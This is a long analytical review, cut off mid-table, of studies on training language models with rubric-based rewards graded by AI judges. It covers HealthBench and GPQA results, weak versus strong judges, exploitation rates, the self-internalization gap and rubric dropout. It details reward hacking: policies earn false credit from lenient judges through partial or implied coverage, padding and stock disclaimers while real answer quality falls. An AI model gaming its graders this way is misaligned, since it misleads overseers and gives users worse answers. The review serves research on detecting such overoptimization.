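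The researchers may have reworded the pitfalls or reversed those verdicts before training. If they didn't, the problem could have affected 13 percent of the medical criteria and 15 percent of the science criteria. Implicit aggregation would be less vulnerable, because a judge given the label "pitfall" alongside the other criteria can probably infer the criterion's purpose.

A serious failure can also lower the score only slightly under explicit aggregation, as in the blood-thinner example. An average medical rubric has 2.4 essential criteria, 2.6 important ones, 1.7 optional ones and one pitfall, for a total weight of about 5.6. A response that fails one essential criterion and meets everything else scores 0.82, even though it is invalid under the rubric writer's instructions.

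### The training setup

Rubrics as Rewards used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. The base version hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini judged them during training.

Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with five kinds of reward:

- Direct scoring, in which the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 without a rubric.
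- Reference-based scoring, in which the judge gives the same kind of rating after comparing the response with the reference answer.
- A predefined rubric, with the same four general criteria for every prompt.
- Explicit aggregation of the rubric written for each prompt.
- Implicit aggregation of the same rubric.

None of these policies was trained against a learned preference model, so the study can't show whether a rubric reward would hold up longer than a learned one.

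### Results on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

The medical test was HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A response gains points for desirable content and loses them for undesirable content, and its score is its net points divided by the total positive points available. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

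Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It beat direct scoring by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so the differences in points are much smaller. Scale AI's post about the study by Gunjal and colleagues reports an increase from 24.9 to 31.9 percent on a HealthBench subset of 1,000 prompts, which is 7 points, or a relative gain of 28 percent.

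The advantage over reference-based scoring was small but consistent. The predefined rubric did worse than the rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires. The coarse reward may also have contributed. With four equally weighted criteria, a response can earn only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so many of the 16 responses to a prompt would tie and GRPO would have little to learn from.

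The HealthBench scores might miss some reward hacking because the researchers used gpt-4o-mini both to grade the test and to supply the training reward. In the main experiment, the physicians' rubrics were not part of training, so a trick that exploited only the content of the training rubrics shouldn't have raised the test score. But a trick that worked on gpt-4o-mini itself, such as a confident tone that leads it to mark a criterion as met, could have raised both the reward and the test score. This is a realistic possibility because *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* later found that gpt-4o-mini could be exploited as a training judge.

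The policies trained with direct and reference-based scoring had the same judge, so the overlap doesn't necessarily favour rubrics. The test format might favour them, though. Training on a rubric teaches a policy to cover many separate points, and about 76 percent of HealthBench's criteria reward the presence of something, according to the same paper. Long answers could therefore score well on HealthBench even if patients would find them less useful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments in which rubric training made answers four times as long and less appropriate to the request.

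That paper also partly supports the choice of implicit aggregation. It attributes much of the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum. Having the judge score the same criteria together as one list recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss.

GPQA-Diamond is the more independent check because it has an answer key. The researchers tested each policy ten times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and used GPT-4o only when a program couldn't find the chosen answer in the output. A policy that had only learned to get high scores from gpt-4o-mini should not have improved on this test, so the gain is good evidence that rubric training did more than that. However, a multiple-choice test can't show whether longer written answers had become padded or overconfident. The reported confidence intervals cover variation among the ten tests, but not any variation between training runs.

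### How much the rubrics added

The researchers also compared ways of writing rubrics. They held out 1,000 HealthBench prompts as a test set, called HealthBench-1k, and trained on about 3,500 of the others. For the training prompts, they could also use the physicians' rubrics.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct scoring | 23.9% |
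| Reference-based scoring | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

All three rubric methods used implicit aggregation. Compared with direct scoring, a rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1 points, a reference answer without a rubric raised it by 7.8, and using both raised it by 12. The reference answer therefore accounts for much of the method's success. Liu and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek-GRM judged correctness far better when it had the right answer.

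Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed reference-based scoring, but the table shows a gap of only 0.3 points. The model-written rubrics' 1.1-point advantage over the physicians' rubrics is also small, and the researchers treat the two as comparable, which is still useful because physicians' time is expensive.

An earlier version of the paper also compared rubrics that different models wrote without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2 percent, gpt-4o-mini's to 32.7 percent, and o3-mini's to 32.4 percent. Rubrics from three Qwen models led to scores between 31.1 and 32.7 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rubrics (31.9 percent) did nearly as well as the 72-billion-parameter model's (32.7 percent). Giving o3-mini reference answers raised its rubrics' score by about 3.5 points, to 35.9 percent, which was a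 larger difference than switching between most of the models made. These results may not carry over to the tasks where laboratories most want rubrics, such as creative writing, because good reference answers are hardest to supply there.

### Smaller judges

Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of different sizes in two ways. The first test did not involve training a policy. The researchers took 3,027 HealthBench answers approved by health practitioners and used o3 to write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle medical error. Judges then rated both versions from 1 to 10. Judges of every size gave the better version the higher score more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved the most.

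This test may have been easier than it looks. If the rubric writer worked from the same approved answers, its rubrics would list much of what o3 later removed or changed. Rubrics written without reference answers also helped, but less. Like DeepSeek's benchmarks, the test used only fixed pairs of answers.

In the second test, the researchers trained a separate policy with each judge and compared the results on medical questions.

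| Training judge | Direct scoring | Rubric, implicit aggregation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 22.0% | 26.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 24.9% | 25.0% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 25.4% | 26.2% | 0.8 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | 2.6 |

The rubric led to a better policy with all four judges, although the gain with Qwen-14B was only 0.1 points. Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics make results vary less with the size of the judge, but the evidence for this is thin. Scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 with direct scoring, and the span for direct scoring is wider only because of the smallest judge. Among the other three, direct scores differ by only 0.5 points, while rubric scores still differ by 2.9.

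If gpt-4o-mini also graded these policies, the policy it had trained had an advantage over the others. A stronger outside judge would show whether that policy's 1.2-point lead over the next best was real.

### What "stable" means in the study

In the Rubrics as Rewards study and Scale AI's post about it, "stable" means consistent across tests or judges, and doesn't describe what happens to a policy as training continues. When Gunjal and colleagues call their training signal stable, they cite gains on both written answers and multiple-choice questions. They also call the supervision stable across judge sizes. Scale AI's post uses the word for the accuracy of judges with a rubric, which remains high for the smallest models.

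The paper reports results from only one point in each run and doesn't plot any score over the course of training. Having a different judge grade responses from several checkpoints would have been enough to show whether quality had already peaked.

In its post, Scale AI calls the method "particularly useful against reward hacking", which is more than the experiments show. In an earlier version of their paper, Gunjal and colleagues suggest that separate, readable criteria should be harder to exploit than an opaque score. They acknowledge in the same version that they had run no controlled analysis of reward hacking, and they leave tests in which a policy tries to game individual criteria to future work.

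By October 2025, other research at Scale AI was less favourable. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes rubrics that stay fixed throughout training as vulnerable to reward hacking. Bing Liu and Yunzhong He worked on both this paper and *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### How long 300 steps were

Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps with an "effective" batch size of 96, but they don't say whether that counts prompts or responses. "Effective" usually means only that the figure is a total across processors or accumulated batches, so it doesn't resolve the question. Either reading is possible, since 96 responses would be exactly 16 for each of six prompts.

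| If 96 counts | Prompts per step | Prompts in 300 steps | Passes over the medical data | Responses graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 96 | 28,800 | 1.4 | 460,800 |
| Responses | 6 | 1,800 | 0.09 | 28,800 |

The run therefore either made about 1.4 passes over the questions, slightly more than the single pass in OpenAI's experiments, or covered only 9 percent of them. Even at 1.4 passes, the policy trained on each rubric only once or twice, so it had little chance to learn what a particular rubric left out. It had far more exposure to the judge, which graded every response.

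DeepSeek limited training with preference rewards to 400 steps, which allowed at most 12,800 general prompts and offers a rough comparison. The Scale AI run used more than twice as many prompts if 96 is the number of prompts, and about a seventh as many if it is the number of responses. The lower figure would put the run well within the range that DeepSeek considered safe for preference rewards. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that rubrics can be used for longer, because DeepSeek's model was much larger and trained with different settings.

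The experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts may have repeated its rubrics more often. If it used the same 300 steps, it made about eight passes over the data if the batch size of 96 counts prompts, or about half a pass if it counts responses. Eight passes would give the policy a real opportunity to exploit gaps in the rubrics. The policy still finished well above direct scoring, at 35.9 percent, but we can't tell from this final result whether it had scored higher earlier in training.

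The short training schedule is the study's clearest limit on how far the policy could move from its starting point. The researchers list no KL setting, so the run may or may not have had a KL penalty. A limit of 3,584 tokens restricted how much the policy could pad its responses. The learning rate did not decline after the first 10 percent of training, so small late updates do not explain why the policy stayed in place.

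The starting model probably also helped. An untuned base model can gain a lot from learning to answer questions clearly and completely, and training with either kind of prompt-specific rubric reward raised its score above that of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The best policy still earned only about a third of the available points on HealthBench-1k, so it could have improved in many ways without tricks. Tricks may matter more once the easy improvements have run out.

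### A checklist study without a continuing loop

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on criteria written for each prompt. They call their method reinforcement learning, but the policy didn't keep producing new responses for the judge to grade.

The researchers used 130,000 instructions from WildChat. For each instruction, a larger Qwen model with 72 billion parameters read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, giving each item a weight from 0 to 100. The starting policy then wrote two responses to each instruction. The larger model scored each response on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged those scores. Where code could check an item exactly, they included the code's result in the average. The weighted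 total determined which response was better, and they kept only the 40 percent of pairs whose two responses differed most in score on at least one item.

The policy learned from these pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO measures the change in each response's likelihood against a reference model, normally the starting policy, which restrains training in a way similar to a KL penalty. Training went through the pairs twice in batches of 1,024, which is only about 100 updates if every instruction supplied a pair before the filter.

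Training with checklists raised the instruction-tuned model's score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1 percent. A policy trained with the same judge but no checklist scored 76.1 percent. On IFEval, where code checks the answers, checklist training raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6 percent, while policies trained on the choices of two learned reward models fell below the starting score. One of those two policies did much better than the checklist-trained policy on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the checklists' advantage was mainly consistency.

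The judge only chose between two responses that the starting policy had already written, and training on a fixed set of such pairs removes much of the risk that matters in a long training run. The study is evidence that checklists can identify better responses, but it provides little evidence about how well they work when a policy keeps adapting to them.

Even so, Viswanathan and colleagues saw apparent reward hacking in their initial experiments. Their models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing what the user asked. To discourage this, the researchers added the same requirement to every checklist: the response must address the request directly, leave out unnecessary information and suit the context. They gave this requirement the maximum weight of 100.

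## Weak and strong judges tracked over five epochs

Gunjal and colleagues measured their policies only at the end of training. Three of them later worked on *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026), which measured quality throughout training. The study compares training with a weak judge and training with a strong one over five epochs, or full passes over the prompts. Every 25 steps, a panel of three models that never supplied reward graded the policy's responses.

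### Four runs with the same settings

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model Gunjal and colleagues had used. It trained on prompts from RubricHub, a public dataset of model-written rubrics, with separate runs for medicine and science. In each subject, one run used gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model from OpenAI. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Training judges and panel members received the same instructions and the same rubrics.

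All four runs used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a limit of 2,000 tokens per response. The last checkpoint came at step 475, so each pass over the prompts took about 95 steps. The policy trained on each rubric about five times, compared with once or twice at most in the main experiment of *Rubrics as Rewards*. This gave it a much better chance to learn what each rubric left out.

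### How often the judges were wrong before training

To choose the training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict. They used the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each subject. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Verdicts | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | gpt-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: agrees with the panel | 92.6 | 92.1 | 82.9 | 61.9 |
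| Medicine: wrongly met | 4.4 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 37.1 |
| Medicine: wrongly unmet | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Science: agrees with the panel | 93.0 | 92.1 | 75.8 | 67.5 |
| Science: wrongly met | 4.1 | 5.5 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Science: wrongly unmet | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

A judge that wrongly marks a criterion as unmet withholds credit from a good response, which can slow learning, while one that wrongly marks it as met can reinforce a response that fails the rubric. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) draws this distinction but doesn't measure either effect in training. In science, gpt-4o-mini wrongly marked criteria as met more than four times as often as it wrongly marked them as unmet.

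Judges with similar overall agreement can differ in how often they wrongly credit criteria. In medicine, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel on 91.0 percent of verdicts and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4 percent, but GPT-5-mini wrongly credited 7.7 percent of criteria and GPT-OSS-20B 5.0 percent. GPT-OSS-20B could therefore be the safer training judge despite its slightly lower agreement.

### The exploitation rate

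These error rates describe responses from a policy that had never trained against the judge. To find out what happened once it had, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria for which the policy newly earned credit over each window of training:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits ten criteria in one window, and the panel then grades the same responses:

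| Panel's verdict | Number of criteria | Counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| All three members say met | 4 | No |
| The members disagree | 2 | No |
| All three members say not met | 4 | Yes |

The exploitation rate is 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. The two disputed criteria don't count even if two of the three panel members rejected them, so the measure is conservative.

A rate that rises during training is better evidence that the policy has learned to exploit the judge than a high rate alone, which ordinary judging errors can produce. Even an unchanged policy writes different responses each time, and some of them gain credit through these errors. The errors are overrepresented among new credits because a criterion that the policy really meets will often have had credit already.

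The rate also doesn't measure how many criteria the policy gains or loses. A policy can improve even as its exploitation rate rises, if its genuine gains outweigh its losses.

### Training with the weak judge

With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate (the share of new credits that the panel unanimously rejected) rose from 39 percent at the start to 65 percent by the end in medicine, and from 63 to 75 percent in science.

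Two outside measures show how this affected the medical policy. One is the panel's score on 300 evaluation prompts with RubricHub rubrics. The other is HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded responses to the same 1,000 prompts at every checkpoint. The table gives both scores as percentages, along with HealthBench results for the strong judge.

| Step | Weak judge: panel score | Weak judge: HealthBench | Strong judge: HealthBench |
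|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 36.5 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose 7.8 points to a peak at step 200, then had fallen 1.5 points by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this loss as a quarter of the gain, but their checkpoint scores put it at about a fifth. The panel's score stayed near its best from step 250 to step 350 before it fell. At 65 percent exploitation, some of the new credits were still genuine, so the fall in the panel's score means that the policy was also losing criteria it had previously met.

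The science run is weaker evidence of a decline. The panel's score rose from 30.2 to 35.7 percent by step 250, then fluctuated and was 35.3 percent at step 450. That looks more like a stall, and we can't tell from one run whether the small drop is real.

The medical run continued past twice the step at which its HealthBench score peaked, so it counts as long by this report's definition. The policy kept 81 percent of its best HealthBench gain, which would correspond to about 1.7 times the distance at which the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to learned reward models peaks. That curve may not apply to rubrics, but the comparison helps explain why the decline looks mild even after a clear peak.

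The 300-step runs in *Rubrics as Rewards* used the same judge and could also have passed a peak. They used a different starting model and batch size, so any peak could have come at a different step.

Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, which trained for 450 and 400 steps. Both models' exploitation rates started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, as in the original run. The panel scored the larger policies higher throughout, even though all three policies earned similar rewards from gpt-4o-mini.

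The panel's score peaked at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy, but for the largest policy, with 32 billion parameters, it was highest at the last checkpoint. The largest policy was therefore still improving by the panel's measure while a growing share of its new credits were false. Its score might have peaked in a longer run, or genuine learning might have kept pace with exploitation for longer.

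### Training with the strong judge

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The panel's scores peaked near the final checkpoint in both subjects. On HealthBench, the medical policy reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and scored 31.6 percent at step 450, keeping 97 percent of its gain.

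This is probably the best published evidence that a fixed rubric can remain a useful reward over several passes through the data. The runs with the weak and strong judges used the same token limit, KL penalty and schedule, so the difference in judges explains why only one policy held its score.

However, the strong judge's run didn't go far enough past its best HealthBench score to rule out a later decline. Step 450 is only about 1.3 times as far into training as step 350. If the policy's distance from its starting point grew in proportion to the number of steps, Gao and colleagues' curve would predict that the policy still had 96 percent of its best gain at step 450. The observed 97 percent is therefore as consistent with the start of a decline as with a lasting plateau.

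In an earlier study of mathematical reasoning, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a policy with a small verifier they had fine-tuned to check answers. The verifier had done well on fixed tests, and it would still have seemed sound if the run had stopped at step 400. Its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's only after about 450 iterations. Evaluation accuracy then fell, and training eventually collapsed.

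That verifier had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the version without fine-tuning didn't cause the same failure, so GPT-OSS-120B may be much harder to exploit. Still, a flat exploitation rate over 475 steps is weaker evidence than it would be over 1,000 steps. *Rubric Dropout* later followed rubric training for 600 steps.

### How the judges gave false credit

To find out why a judge had given false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations from the judge and the panel. It described in one sentence which requirement the judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the medical or scientific subject. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into types. Three kinds of failure kept recurring (the medical examples below are invented):

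- **Partial satisfaction.** A criterion has several parts, and the judge gives credit after finding only some of them. For example, the criterion asks for three warning signs with an explanation of each, and the response lists three but explains one.
- **Implied content.** The judge treats something the response only suggests as if the response had stated it. A criterion might require the reason for not driving after taking a sedative, while the response only advises against driving.
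- **Imprecise matching.** The response covers the right topic but makes a different claim. A criterion might require the statement that antibiotics don't treat viruses, and the judge accepts a statement that antibiotics have side effects.

The first kind of failure happened even though every judge had instructions to mark a compound criterion as met only if the response satisfied all its parts.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports similar mistakes in research and programming tasks. One judge passed a table row that gave a market, a study period and a conclusion but lacked other required fields. In another case, a criterion required the model to read a file before editing it. The judge passed a model that had just created the file, on the grounds that the model already knew the contents.

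All these failures make it easier to earn credit for brief mentions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured that incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical prompts. Inserting the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the rubric reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Paraphrasing the answer without changing its meaning raised it by 1.1, and deleting the answer's key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy trained on this reward would earn more by naming another item than by keeping the key advice.

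### The self-internalization gap

Running a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper test that requires no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares what the policy writes when given the rubric with what it is likely to write without the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives the user's question together with the rubric and writes a response y. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds that same response with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

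gap = the average of [log-probability of y without the rubric − log-probability of y with the rubric]

The log-probabilities are per-token averages. The gap is normally negative because a response written from the rubric is less likely when the rubric is absent. Apart from the averaging over tokens, the gap equals minus the KL divergence between the policy's output with and without the rubric.

Suppose that before training the average log-probability per token is −0.4 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, a gap of −0.5. If training raises the second figure to −0.6 and leaves the first unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.2, and the policy has become more likely to cover the rubric's points without being given the rubric. If the gap later widens to −0.3, the policy is moving away from the responses it would write when given the rubric, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

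In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak medical judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter policy. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score.

Choosing a checkpoint by the gap would have resulted in a panel score at most 0.13 percent below that of the best checkpoint, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent below when choosing by the weak judge's own reward. The gap was the better guide, but the losses were small under both methods because the panel's scores hadn't fallen far by the end of these runs.

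If the policy's responses with the rubric got worse during training, the gap could close without any improvement, and the signal would be meaningless. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel grade those responses in the two weak-judge runs. The responses scored 75 to 83 percent in medicine and 65 to 69 percent in science, with no decline. The untrained medical policy scored 75 percent when it could read the rubric, about twice what the trained policy scored without it. The policy could already produce most of the required content, and training was mainly teaching it what to include when it can't see the rubric.

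Responses grew more under the weak judges than under the strong ones, yet the gap stopped closing only under the weak judges. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the closing gap, that longer responses are easier to predict because they repeat headings and stock phrases.

The gap is limited as a stopping signal because its target is whatever the policy writes to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, the gap can keep closing while the answers get worse for users.

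### When judges don't have the rubric

The second half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests for this possibility. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the final medical policy trained with the strong judge. The three panel members judged the pairs twice, once with the rubric and once without.

The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues then set ties aside and took majority votes, which left 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained policy when it had the rubric and the starting model when it didn't.

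The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Starting model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave the trained policy lower overall ratings, so the result didn't depend on one unusual judge.

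The other runs moved in the same direction, though quality fell less with the strong judges. Across all four runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak medical judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 with the weak science judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even the policy trained with the strong science judge, which declined the least, won only 37.6 percent of its comparisons with the starting model.

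In the strong-judge runs, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points and held, but that score also comes from a rubric. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating from judges without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and they preferred the starting model in 407 of the 718 comparisons that weren't ties. The proxy reward rose while this broader measure of quality fell slightly, which is overoptimization even though the strong judge applied the rubric fairly accurately.

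*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a similar test and confirms the reversal in medicine, but finds more mixed results elsewhere. After 300 steps of rubric training on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, two judges without a rubric compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that the untrained model won.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
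|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed almost completely in science. There, DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. A judge's verdict on whether quality has fallen can therefore depend on how it weighs completeness against focus.

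In the same study, the policy's medical score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 55.8 percent before training to 35.9 percent after 50 steps and 23.8 percent after 300. Its rubric score finished above its starting level. No saved checkpoint beat the starting score on the physicians' criteria, so the results show no early improvement that stopping sooner could have preserved.

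### Judge error and rubric omission

Judge errors and rubric omissions need different remedies. A better judge can correct false credit, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

Suppose a rubric for a question about caring for stitches has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine require particular content, and one requires the response to contain no false statements. If the judge applies every criterion correctly, a short, accurate answer that covers four of the content criteria scores 0.5, and a long answer that covers seven but makes two false claims scores 0.7. The long answer loses 0.1 for the false claims but gains 0.3 for meeting three more content criteria. Putting the most urgent advice on the second page wouldn't change its score.

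Real criteria divide in close to the same way as those in this example. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 medical criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while 8.6 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training with the strong judge raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

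Safety disclaimers improved the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. Disclaimers are an easy way to gain reward because a policy can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but can't list every false or distracting statement a policy might add, so most rubrics probably have omissions, even those written by experts. HealthBench is somewhat better balanced, with 22.5 percent of its weight on absence criteria, and quality declined less on its prompts. That fits the explanation, but the policy didn't train on HealthBench, so the result doesn't show what a more balanced training rubric would do.

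*RubricBench* (2026) separates rubric error from judge error by giving the same judge different rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 46.7 percent with model-generated rubrics and 73.4 percent with human-written ones. GPT-5.1 scored 54.6 and 82.9 percent. Switching to human-written rubrics added 27 or 28 points, while switching to GPT-5.1 added 8 to 10. These results come from a fixed benchmark, but they suggest that a laboratory could gain more from improving its rubrics than from replacing its judge.

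### What the measurements depend on

All four main runs used a policy with 7 billion parameters, and the repeats with larger models used only the weak judge. We don't know whether a larger policy would find weaknesses in GPT-OSS-120B that the smaller one missed. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of the cost, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for variation between training runs.

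The panel is only a partial substitute for people. Compared with about 3,200 verdicts per subject from medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both subjects, while gpt-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Experts also disagree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, pairs of experts scored 81.3 on the same measure, though on different tasks.

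By this standard, the strong training judge was about as accurate as the panel that assessed it, so some of the 15 to 28 percent of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. This makes the level of exploitation in the strong-judge runs uncertain, but a constant error rate in the panel wouldn't create or hide a trend. Errors that the panel shared with the judge could hide one, because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member makes the same mistake as the judge. The expert labels covered responses from older GPT-4 models, so they don't show how accurate the panel was on responses from a policy that had trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

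The comparison without rubrics also used criteria. Its instructions included ratings for conciseness and relevance, and a rule that a response listing many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter, accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it works against the style that rubric training produces. Patients or doctors comparing the answers might have preferred the starting model by a smaller margin, or not at all.

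The evidence about length is correlational. Medical responses under the strong judge grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones increased. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong, so the added errors seem to come from making more claims.

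Limiting length may not solve the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the response limit, which made answers 42 percent shorter, but their score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1 percent. Keeping the wording of the criteria but requiring groups of them to be met together raised the score to 34.9 percent. Much of the damage that Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to missing criteria may therefore come from adding up the scores of the criteria already in the rubrics. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations, because they never changed the rubrics or how the reward combined the criteria.

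The KL penalty also stayed the same in every run, at 0.01. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested that coefficient with its own policy, and the score on the physicians' criteria ended at 27.9 percent, barely above the 26.0 percent without a penalty. A coefficient of 0.04 kept the score at 49.3 percent, close to the untrained model's 54.1, but the policy gained only 1.8 points on its rubric score instead of 5.5. If the penalty worked similarly in the Scale AI runs, it was too weak to protect the qualities missing from the rubric, and a penalty strong enough to protect them would have prevented most of the learning.

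## Rubric training followed for 600 steps, and random dropping of criteria

When Mahmoud and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini as the training judge, their medical policy lost about a fifth of its best HealthBench gain by the end of the run. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, August 2026) tracked other policies trained with the same judge for 600 steps and found a much steeper fall in science. As a remedy, the paper tests leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step.

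### How the runs worked

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and a learning rate of 0.000001, and they mention no KL penalty. The prompts and rubrics came from the medical and science parts of *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of about 110,000 questions. The medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, four times as many as in the study by Gunjal and colleagues.

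Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from a benchmark outside its training data. The medical policies answered the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, and the science policies answered questions from ResearchQA. Some of RubricHub's science prompts come from ResearchQA, so the reported science scores cover only the 368 test questions that never occur in training.

Two judges graded each answer against the benchmark's own rubric. One was gpt-4o-mini, which also provided the training reward. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which provided no reward and costs about 20 times as much per token.

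The 600 steps amount to about 1.3 passes over the prompts. With 29,418 science prompts, that works out at roughly 64 prompts per step.

### The rise and fall without dropout

The table shows the results for the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, when it trained on full rubrics. (The third row adds the reported gap between the judges to Sonnet's score.)

| Measure | Medicine, HealthBench-Hard | Science, ResearchQA |
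|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's best score | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet's mean score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| gpt-4o-mini's mean score, steps 400–600 | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| Mean reward on training prompts, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

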